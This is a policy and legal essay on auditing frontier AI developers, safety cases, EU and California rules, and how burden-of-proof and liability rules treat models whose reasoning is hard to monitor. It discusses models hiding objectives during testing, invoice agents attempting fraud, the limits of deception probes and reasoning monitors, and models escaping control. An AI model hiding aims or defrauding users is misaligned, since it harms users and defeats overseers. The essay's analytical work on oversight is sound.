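When the paper appeared in January 2026, only level 1 was in use. An early example was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The paper recommends level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. It suggests level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only with heavy investment. Price is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since a $5 million audit would add 0.5% to the cost of a model that takes $1 billion to train.

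Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead. An auditor might approve a chatbot while the company runs a more dangerous prototype internally, like the one OpenAI mainly blames for the attack on Hugging Face. The company might also give the chatbot a new tool the day after the audit. At the higher levels, auditors would therefore monitor the company continuously, and a certificate would lapse after any important change.

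The levels measure access and trust, not how well anyone understands the model. Auditors at level 3 could establish exactly how a company trained its agent and still not know whether the agent has a hidden aim.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference. Like the courtroom version, this rule wouldn't cover a company that opens all its files but whose design still prevents verification. Financial auditing offers a better model. An accountant who can't get enough evidence has to qualify the audit opinion or decline to give one, even if the records burned in an accidental fire. An AI auditor could likewise decline to give an opinion on whether a model has hidden aims, without accusing the developer of anything. Customers, insurers and regulators would then know that the auditor had been unable to check.

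### Is it necessary to look inside the model?

Two position papers from May 2026 give opposing answers. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that good behaviour in tests can't rule out a hidden objective, since a model can hide one during testing. Cohen and colleagues made the same argument about long-term planning agents. Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and looked closely at seven. In each of the seven, outside evaluators could not get the access they would need to check every safety claim. Seth and Sankarapu relied partly on judgement for these ratings, and they checked only four of the 21 against the original text.

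Their remedy is to add evidence from inside the model. For a claim that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, the developer would supply three things:

- A linear probe, which is a simple formula that predicts from the model's internal numbers whether a request will trigger a refusal.
- An activation-patching test, which alters some of those numbers to find out which parts of the model produce the refusal.
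- A comparison of the model before and after safety training.

An independent verifier would repeat each test on a secured computer, using minimum standards set in advance, and publish the result even if the test failed.

Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe that caught 95% of deceptive responses would flag 950 deceptive responses and 9,990 honest ones in a million, so about 91% of its flags would be false. The probe would be useful for deciding what to investigate, but a lack of flags would not prove that a model is honest.

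*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that understanding a model's internal workings is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding whether to deploy it. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains work, relying instead on exams, supervision, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. Understanding a model also doesn't guarantee control over it. In one clinical study, researchers could detect hazards from a model's internal numbers far better than the model acted on them in its answers, with a gap of 53 percentage points.

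They would authorise particular uses instead of whole models, because ability varies sharply between similar tasks. Consultants in one experiment did better with AI on many tasks, but on one complex problem those using it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer. A use would have to meet six conditions: a defined domain, outputs that someone can check, monitoring after release, a named responsible party, a way to appeal, and a plan for withdrawal. Each condition scores 1 if the deployer meets it and 0 if not, and the overall score is the lowest of the six:

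*VC* = min(*v*₁, …, *v*₆)

A single zero blocks the use, however good the other evidence is.

This approach suits systems whose mistakes are noticed and do limited damage, such as software that reads medical scans or screens job applicants. It works much less well for a model that might escape human control, because monitoring and withdrawal help only if people can still act after the first serious failure. A hospital can suspend a dangerous surgeon, but thousands of copies of a model may share the same hidden aim. Seth and Sankarapu have the better argument about claims involving hidden objectives or deception.

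The papers agree more than their titles suggest. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to measure bias or to show that a model has a dangerous ability, and Konrad and colleagues accept that internal evidence is probably the most direct sign of deceptive objectives. They disagree most about what to do when no adequate check exists. If internal evidence turns out to be unreliable, Seth and Sankarapu would have the law require developers to substantiate less. Konrad and colleagues would not let a system that can't be adequately checked make important decisions by itself, though it could still advise a named person. The company that wants to use the system would have to accept that restriction.

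### Safety cases and their authors

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must support every step of the argument. A regulator who finds a gap can reject the case without showing that the model is dangerous.

Suppose the maker of the invoice agent has to show that the agent makes no more than one fraudulent payment in ten million tasks. Tests suggest that the agent attempts fraud once in a million tasks and that a monitor reading its reasoning stops 90% of attempts, so the company meets the requirement. The company then switches to a model with less readable reasoning, and new tests show only that the monitor stops between 50% and 90% of attempts. The company can now show only that the agent makes no more than one fraudulent payment in two million tasks, so it no longer meets the requirement, even if the new agent is just as safe.

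But this works only if someone other than the developer can reject the safety case. In OpenAI's November study, which Pachocki co-wrote, the researchers call monitorability "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases. Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported a substantial decline in monitorability in the same document where it classified Astra as its first model with a Critical cybersecurity rating, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI included an evaluation of Astra's monitorability by the UK's AI Security Institute, but OpenAI itself decided to release the model.

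A developer that controls the evidence can also choose which results to present. Suppose an agent fails 10% of tasks, and each test consists of 20 tasks. The chance of a perfect score on one test is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the developer runs ten such tests and reports only the best, it has about a 73% chance of reporting a perfect score. A level 2 auditor could catch this by reading the test logs and repeating some of the tests. Developers could also register their tests in advance, as many scientists do.

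A developer that skips a test for fear of the result is harder to catch. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found a pattern of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. An auditor therefore needs the freedom to choose tests that the developer left out.

### What the EU code and California's SB 53 require

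The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. The code is voluntary, and companies may use other means to show that they comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Developers who sign its safety chapter send reports on their most capable models to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Charnock and colleagues quote a requirement to describe how a model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing other models.

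The monitorability filing that Constantin describes also goes to the AI Office, so the code called on OpenAI to tell the Office how well others could monitor Astra. This duty applies whether or not there is a public dispute or a special request.

The code's rules on outside testing come closest to attaching a consequence to a developer's choice of architecture. Signatories must have independent evaluators test their models, with two exceptions described in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, judged partly by whether their architectures are similar. A developer that adopts a new, less readable architecture may therefore lose this exemption, but the only result is more testing, which may reveal little about an opaque model. The second applies when a developer can't appoint a qualified evaluator, so it could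 help the makers of models that few people know how to evaluate.

According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures since 2 August 2026. She argues that the Office still can't see some of the most important choices, such as what a company means by "safe" and when it decides to stop testing. Developers don't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes listing such choices publicly, which would make them visible without dictating them. The choice between a readable and a less readable architecture would belong on that list.

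California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, relies more heavily on developers' own reports. Charnock and colleagues report that developers must assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally and send the state quarterly summaries. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required third parties to assess safety, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. According to Seth and Sankarapu, SB 53 kept the earlier bill's claims about catastrophic risk but dropped the requirement for third-party assessments.

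Neither the code nor SB 53 sets a specific penalty for a design that prevents verification. The AI Office could try to use its power to request corrective measures against such a design, but a developer that accurately reports a loss of monitorability has complied with the reporting rules.

### A duty to document decisions

Kierans and colleagues argue that American courts can already hold AI companies to standards that are formally voluntary. They rely on a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs had one at the time, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, an AI company might breach its duty of care even if its competitors are no more careful.

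Kierans and colleagues take the standard of care for AI from the risk management framework of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST suggests, among other things, having a plan for halting a system whose risks are unacceptable. Many frontier developers appear not to have one, and Kierans and colleagues argue that this may already breach their duty of care. A court might hesitate to find a breach, since NIST tells companies to apply the framework as best suits their needs.

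The paper's case for documentation is stronger. Developers would record what they expected a model to be able to do before they trained it, how they tested it, what surprised them and why they accepted particular risks. Aviation rules already require this kind of record throughout the life of a piece of software. Such a record for Astra would show which alternatives OpenAI considered and how much monitorability it expected to lose. The record could not reveal what the model was thinking before an accident, but it would help a court decide whether the design was a reasonable choice.

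Kierans and colleagues expect documentation to reduce the liability of responsible developers. That is plausible for a company that made careful decisions, but a candid memo would be evidence against a careless one, and its lawyers might advise writing less. A documentation duty therefore needs a consequence for failing to keep records as well as for refusing to hand them over. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive, which the paper discusses, covered only the refusal.

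### Leaks, independence and scarce expertise

Giving auditors deep access creates a security risk. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards, and at least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, and that different auditors see different secrets. Cryptography may eventually let a company prove a fact about its model without revealing anything else. Anthropic and the UK institute have tested a method for keeping both the model and the evaluation confidential, but only on small systems. Seth and Sankarapu say that secured computers can't yet run models with 405 billion or more parameters at a reasonable cost. Security for the largest models therefore still depends mainly on vetting people.

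Auditors may also go easy on the companies that pay them. The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard showed what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Financial rules often treat independence as threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. With about five frontier developers, an auditor that worked only for them and charged equal fees would get 20% of its income from each. To bring each developer's share below 15%, it would need to earn more than a quarter of its income elsewhere.

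Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require a waiting period when people move between the AI and auditing industries. They also want a non-profit body to inspect auditors against government-approved standards and revoke their credentials if necessary. At level 3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. That seems worth requiring before level 3, because a company that pays for its own audits can choose a more agreeable auditor next time.

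Strict independence rules leave even fewer eligible experts, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for their developers. Brundage and colleagues would let former employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor with no such ties. They also propose accreditation, and training for academic researchers who already have many of the necessary skills. Auditors may still decline to audit the riskiest models for fear that an unhappy company will sue. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors from such lawsuits if they work in good faith and follow accepted practice.

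A developer might also use an audit to defend itself in court. Favourable findings should help a company that took care, but some proposals would go further and limit the liability of companies that submit to audits. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving broad protection in return for a shallow audit. They think the case for protection is strongest when a customer knowingly misuses a model in a way that good safeguards could not have prevented.

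Any protection should also be limited to what the auditor's findings cover. Suppose an auditor approves the invoice company's data security but declines to give an opinion on its agent's unreadable reasoning. The company could then rely on the audit if a hacker stole customer records, but not if the agent paid a fraudster.

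## When moving the burden of proof helps and when it backfires

An auditor can decline to give an opinion on a model that nobody can check, but if the model injures someone, a court has to rule for one side. Four questions help compare cases with missing evidence. Did the company control the choice that removed the evidence? Could it foresee that the evidence would be lost? Did it have a checkable alternative at a tolerable cost? Did anything apart from the missing evidence point to harm or a defect?

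### Comparing the cases

| Case | Control over the choice | Foreseeable loss of evidence | Checkable alternative | Independent sign of harm or defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motel pool (*Haft*) | Yes | Yes | Yes, hiring a lifeguard | Yes, a broken safety law and a small, nearly empty pool |
| Danfoss's payroll | Yes | Yes | Yes, explaining its criteria | Yes, a 6.85% pay gap |
| Tesla's crash file | Yes | Yes | Yes, keeping and finding the file | Yes, a crash with Autopilot on |
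| Toyota's throttle software | Yes | Probably | Probably, recording restarts | Partly, skid marks and no mechanical fault |
| Oven agent without logs | Yes | Yes | Yes, a log of actions | Only if the owner's phone survives |
| Undisclosed training data | Yes | Yes | Yes, signed records | The French bill requires one; the European Parliament's proposal does not |
| Weak REACH dossier | Yes | Yes | Usually, running the missing study | None required |
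| OpenAI's Astra | Partly | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Weapons tests of 2025 | No | No evidence to lose | Only holding back the model | No |

The courts in *Haft* and *Danfoss*, which moved the burden of proof, could answer yes to all four questions. The court in *Benavides* could too, but the plaintiffs had recovered Tesla's file, so no presumption was needed to make up for missing evidence.

For Astra, only one answer is a clear yes. OpenAI could foresee the problem, since its chief scientist had co-written the 2025 warning about it, as Constantin points out. But it is unclear how much of the loss came from OpenAI's choice of architecture, and Astra behaved better than its predecessor in tests. If an Astra agent emptied a customer's bank account, the last answer would change, and the case for moving the burden of proof would be much stronger.

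The question about alternatives matters because a company can't respond to a rule by building something that does not exist. The question about an independent sign protects companies that did nothing wrong. Without it, anyone who used an opaque model and later suffered a loss could make the developer prove that the model did not cause it.

### What a missing log reveals

Suppose that 1,000 AI systems have been involved in accidents and that 200 of them are defective. Logs are missing for 40% of the defective systems and 10% of the sound ones, perhaps because some developers that suspect a fault prefer not to record it. Then 80 defective systems and 80 sound ones have no logs, so learning that a system has no log raises the probability of a defect from 20% to 50%. An American claimant with the burden of proof and no other evidence would lose at exactly 50%, but would win if the developer had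 the burden instead.

Missing logs suggest a defect only because the makers of defective systems drop logs more often. If every developer drops them to save money, all 1,000 logs are missing and the probability of a defect stays at 20%. If half of developers drop them and the rest behave as before, logs are missing for 140 defective systems and 440 sound ones, so the probability that a system without logs is defective is about 24%.

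An unreadable architecture is probably even weaker evidence of a defect than a missing log. A developer can switch off logging after a worrying test, but it chooses an architecture before training, when it can't know whether the finished model will have a particular defect.

A court can draw a much stronger inference when the evidence exists. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, imagine that both sides can present evidence that settles whether the defendant was careful, such as an undisputed videotape. Everyone knows that the plaintiff will win if nobody presents it. A careful defendant would present the tape, so a court that never sees it can conclude that the defendant was careless, whether the law requires 1% or 99% confidence. This reasoning applies to a developer that withholds its logs, but not to one that never kept any.

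### Who can produce the evidence most cheaply

Hay and Spier see the burden of proof mainly as a way to reduce the cost of lawsuits. They use the term for the duty to present evidence, which lawyers also call the burden of production. In their model, the party with this duty presents the evidence only if it is favourable, since otherwise that party would be paying to lose. The plaintiff should have the duty if

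P(violation) × plaintiff's cost < P(no violation) × defendant's cost

where the probabilities take account of what the court already knows about the accident.

In one of their examples, defendants obey the law 90% of the time and proof costs the plaintiff 50% more than the defendant. The plaintiff should then present the evidence unless the accident is at least six times as likely after a violation as without one. A surgical instrument left inside a patient would probably pass that test, because careful surgeons almost never leave one behind, but an unsuccessful operation would not. Costs explain other exceptions, such as the rule that someone who claims to have repaid a debt usually has to prove it, because producing a receipt is easier than proving that no payment took place.

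A developer with good logs is like a debtor with a receipt. Suppose an injured person would have to pay experts $600,000 to work out what an agent did, while the developer could search its own logs for $20,000. If developers obey the law 90% of the time, the developer should have to present the evidence, even if violations don't make accidents more likely.

Letting the injured person demand the developer's files doesn't remove the difference in cost. As Hay and Spier note, a plaintiff has no reason to believe a defendant who says a file contains nothing useful, and may pay to search it anyway. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) finds that claims about automated systems often fail before trial because people need evidence to get access to the files where they would find it.

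Moving the burden also encourages some people to sue without a good case, because a defendant that would have to pay for proof will offer something to settle even a baseless claim. Hay examined this problem in a separate model and called both the decision to sue and the possibility of settlement critical to understanding the burden's effects.

Hay and Spier's model does not fit the drone with the unreadable control system, because neither side could produce the decisive evidence at any price. Moving the burden there would save no money on experts and would mainly determine who pays. The model also suggests that, when the evidence is clear and cheap to present, the burden does not affect how much care defendants take, provided the law requires sensible precautions, because only careless defendants lose, whoever has to present the evidence. But if a developer can choose a design that leaves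 no evidence, a careless developer may win too.

### How much opacity saves a developer

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing $500 million in harm, an expected harm of $5 million. A checkable design costs $1 million more than an opaque one. Victims win 60% of cases against the checkable design but only 10% against the opaque one, because they can rarely prove what went wrong. Leaving out legal fees, the developer faces these expected costs:

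| Situation | Checkable design | Opaque design | Cheaper design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims bear the burden | $4 million | $0.5 million | Opaque, by $3.5 million |
| Burden shifts for the opaque design, and victims win 90% | $4 million | $4.5 million | Checkable, by $0.5 million |
| Same shift, but checkability costs $2 million | $5 million | $4.5 million | Opaque, by $0.5 million |

With *p* as the probability of the harm, *H* as its size, and *w* as the share of cases that victims win, the shift makes a checkable design cheaper only if its extra cost *C* satisfies

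*C* < (*w*(opaque) − *w*(checkable)) × *p* × *H*

In this example, the limit is 30% of $5 million, or $1.5 million. Even if victims won every case against the opaque design, the limit would be only $2 million.

Shifting the burden of proof works here because it makes the developer of the opaque design pay too often. If the developer is responsible for the harm in 60% of cases but victims win 90% of them, it pays in some cases where it was not responsible. Porat and Stein's remedy would avoid this by compensating victims for the lost value of their claims. The opaque design would then cost the developer $3 million in liability, the same as the checkable design, but the developer would still save the $1 million that checkability costs.

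That may be the right result if checkability only helps courts decide whom to blame. But suppose a monitor can halve the risk by reading the system's reasoning. The checkable design then prevents $2.5 million in expected harm for $1 million, and its expected liability falls to $1.5 million. It costs the developer $2.5 million in total, compared with $3 million for the opaque design under Porat and Stein's remedy. The developer now has a reason to choose the checkable design without paying for harm it did not cause.

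Companies already respond to liability by limiting what others can find out. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites evidence from cyber insurance that companies bury the findings of investigations because the findings could be evidence of negligence. An AI developer that can choose its model's architecture can go further and avoid creating much of that evidence.

### Deterring harm without deterring useful systems

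In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) considers how strong the evidence against a defendant should have to be, rather than which side should present it. The two questions are connected because a claimant who no longer has to prove a point can win with less evidence. Requiring less evidence deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages useful acts by people who fear being held liable by mistake. The best requirement depends on how large these two effects are, and that has little to do with whether a claim is more than 50% likely to be true.

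Kaplow compares this with medicine. Before recommending surgery, doctors consider how much it would help a sick patient and harm a healthy one, not just whether the patient is more than 50% likely to have the disease. In law, Kaplow would accept weak evidence if the harm is extreme and easy to deter, and little useful activity is at risk. He would require strong evidence if the harm is small and hard to deter, and many useful activities are at risk.

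An agent that controls a city's water supply could fit the first description if simple precautions would prevent most disasters. Software that helps doctors read scans is closer to the second, because fear of lawsuits could keep many good versions off the market. Kaplow acknowledges that the relevant quantities are hard to measure. A legislature could at least set different rules for different uses, which would be more practical than asking each jury to estimate how many useful products its verdict will discourage.

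A result in Sanchirico's *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (2008) seems to count against moving the burden to developers. When a trial concerns how one party behaved, that party has the strongest incentive to behave well if the other party has the burden of proof. The law usually assigns the burden this way. An injured person has to prove the defendant's negligence, while the defendant typically has to prove that the injured person was careless too.

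The result is a good reason to leave the burden of proof with the injured person when useful evidence of the developer's conduct exists. It is a weaker objection to a rule about opaque designs, because the parties would seldom disagree about whether the developer kept a log. The rule would shift the burden on one question, such as what caused the accident, to influence a separate choice that is easy to prove, such as whether to keep a log.

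### Bathaee's sliding scale

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, proposes making liability depend on how transparent an AI system is and how closely people supervise it. The problem he addresses is that many legal tests ask what a person intended or could foresee. These tests can fail when a system reaches decisions that its own creator can neither explain nor predict. His scale has four parts:

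| | Transparent | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| **More supervision** | The usual tests of intent and causation | Relying on a system one can't understand counts as evidence of intent and affects what was foreseeable |
| **Less supervision** | Looser tests, including whether the creator or user was careless | Broad liability, with the creator or user bearing the risks of opacity |

A bank that relies on an opaque system to value homes could be liable to investors if it ignored obvious errors or failed to test the system. Because a person makes the final decision, a court can ask whether relying on the system was reasonable. For autonomous systems, Bathaee applies the law on employers and their agents. In a dangerous setting, such as a medical procedure, the creator or user would answer for the system's mistakes, much as a tavern owner answers for a servant who sells bad wine. In less dangerous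 settings, they would be liable only if they were careless, but using an opaque system might be enough to show carelessness.

He would also move the burden of proof in areas of law where a defendant's reasons matter, such as securities and antitrust. Anyone who relied on an opaque autonomous system would have to prove that its decisions were justified. To decide causation, a court would ask whether the harm was a foreseeable result of letting such a system act alone, not whether anyone could have predicted the particular mistake.

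The scale usefully lets a developer with no readable alternative reduce its liability by adding supervision, but that supervision may exist only on paper. A clerk who approves 1,000 payments a day from an agent whose reasoning nobody can read is unlikely to catch a clever fraud. A court would have to ask what the supervisor could see and how often they had stopped the system.

Bathaee's rule also covers users, who often have no control over the design. A florist who buys an ordering agent didn't choose its architecture and may not know that a more readable one exists. It would be fairer to hold the florist responsible for how she used the agent and the developer responsible for making it opaque.

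### Closed or registered

A November 2026 proposal would let developers choose between two kinds of accountability. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026), a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that when a model "goes rogue", responsibility should extend to the people who supplied its data, ranked its answers, wrote its principles and set the limits it crossed, because the model has not acted alone.

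Under the proposal, a developer that keeps its methods closed would answer for every reported effect of its model, and would have to show that the model did not cause a reported harm. A developer that registered with a public authority how it trains and runs its models would instead be judged on whether it met a recognised standard. Singhal accepts that this would slow development, but hopes to keep people from coming to treat deaths caused by AI as unavoidable accidents.

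The proposal gives developers a clear reason to open their records, and they could register with an authority without publishing trade secrets. Its main weakness is that a report alone would shift the burden. Suppose that 100 million people use a closed developer's chatbot, and one in 1,000 of them has a medical emergency during the year that is unrelated to the chatbot. If 1% of those people blame the chatbot, the developer has to disprove 1,000 claims. At $20,000 each, that would cost $20 million even though the chatbot harmed nobody. Requiring a specific sign of a connection, such as a conversation in which the chatbot gave the dangerous advice, would exclude most of these claims.

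The proposal also targets developers who keep information secret, rather than those who build models whose reasoning is hard to read. A developer could register a model that does nearly all its reasoning in internal numbers and be treated better than a competitor whose model is readable but whose training data is secret. That would change only if the standard covered monitorability, and Singhal doesn't specify what the standard would contain.

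Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a newsletter essay on AI policy, considers a similar compromise that would effectively protect companies from liability if they followed the industry's best practices. A start-up could ignore those practices if it trusted its own methods and had insurance. This leaves more room for new ideas than a compulsory standard, but someone injured by a company that followed the practices might receive nothing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against giving companies blanket immunity in exchange for a certificate.

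### If no large model is fully verifiable

Taylor and colleagues write that developers cannot yet guarantee that their most advanced systems will always behave as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. If courts moved the burden of proof for every model that nobody can fully verify, they would move it for all of the most advanced ones.

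This would defeat the purpose of the rule. In the earlier example, victims would win 90% of cases against either design. The checkable design would cost the developer $5.5 million and the opaque one $4.5 million, so the developer would save $1 million by choosing the opaque design.

Courts can avoid this by asking whether the developer could have preserved evidence on the point in dispute. A log can show whether an agent turned on an oven even if nobody understands the agent's model. Bathaee's scale needs a similar refinement, since all frontier models are black boxes to some extent. Opaque serial depth, which researchers defined after he wrote, could help. Singhal's proposal largely avoids the problem, because a developer can register its practices without being able to explain its model.

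### When the opaque design is safer

Astra shows that a model can become harder to monitor while apparently behaving better. A rule that pushed developers back to more readable but more dangerous models would do harm.

Liability is less likely than a ban to steer developers away from a safer but opaque design, because a developer pays only when harm occurs. Suppose the opaque design in the example has a 0.5% chance of causing the harm instead of 1%. Even if victims win 90% of cases, its expected cost is $2.25 million, compared with $4 million for the checkable design, so the developer would still choose the opaque one. The rule would steer the developer away from the opaque design only if it were slightly safer, with a risk between about 0.89% and 1%.

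The developer has to estimate these risks itself, and opacity makes its estimates less reliable. But it would be staking its own money on them, which tests its confidence better than a press release does. The same reasoning supports Bathaee's scale. It supports Singhal's proposal less well, because the number of mistaken reports depends on how many people use a model, so a safe, popular model could cost its developer more than a dangerous one with few users.

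### Small developers, open models and foreign rivals

Bathaee himself worries that unpredictable liability would keep new companies out of the market, since only firms with large reserves could take the risk. The fixed cost of making systems checkable has a similar effect. A rule can reduce the problem by requiring only cheap records from every developer and reserving more expensive duties for those whose systems could do great damage.

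Developers that publish their models' weights can't log what a model does on someone else's computer. Whoever runs the model should therefore answer for missing logs, while the original developer should answer for the model's architecture and training records. Singhal's option might suit open developers that already publish their data and methods, although registering in many countries would be hard for a group of volunteers.

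Foreign rivals gain less of an advantage if the rule depends on where a product is sold rather than where its developer is based, as with the EU's Product Liability Directive and REACH. But a court judgment is hard to enforce against a foreign company with no local assets, and such a company could still sell cheaper opaque models in other countries. The size of this advantage depends on the monitorability tax, which is probably modest for looping but could be much larger for models that reason entirely in internal numbers. A country that acted alone in discouraging such models could lose business without making the world much safer.

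### Harms larger than the developer

A company can't pay more than it has. If the developer in the example is worth only $100 million, a $500 million disaster costs it at most $100 million. Under the shifted burden, its expected liability is $900,000 for the opaque design and $600,000 for the checkable one. The checkable design saves it $300,000 in expected liability but costs $1 million more, so the developer chooses the opaque one. The company would have to be worth more than about $333 million for the shift to change its decision.

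Even a rich company may not respond as the calculation predicts. Hyperdimensional argues that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. It suggests that collective insurance, like the American nuclear industry's, may eventually be needed.

Compulsory insurance could restore some of the incentive. An insurer that had to cover the full $500 million would expect to pay $4.5 million for the opaque design and $3 million for the checkable one. If its premiums reflected that difference, even a small developer would save money by spending $1 million to make its design checkable. To tell the designs apart, the insurer would need developers to disclose how their models work and what they record.

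No insurer could cover a disaster that killed millions of people, and compensation couldn't help the dead. For such risks, a government has to decide before release whether to allow the system. Kaplow treats permission for future conduct as a separate problem from liability for past conduct. A drug regulator considers how large the benefits and harms are as well as how likely they are, so it may approve a drug that helps fewer than half of patients if the benefit is dramatic and the side effects are mild. An AI regulator could likewise refuse a system that would probably be harmless but might cause a catastrophe.
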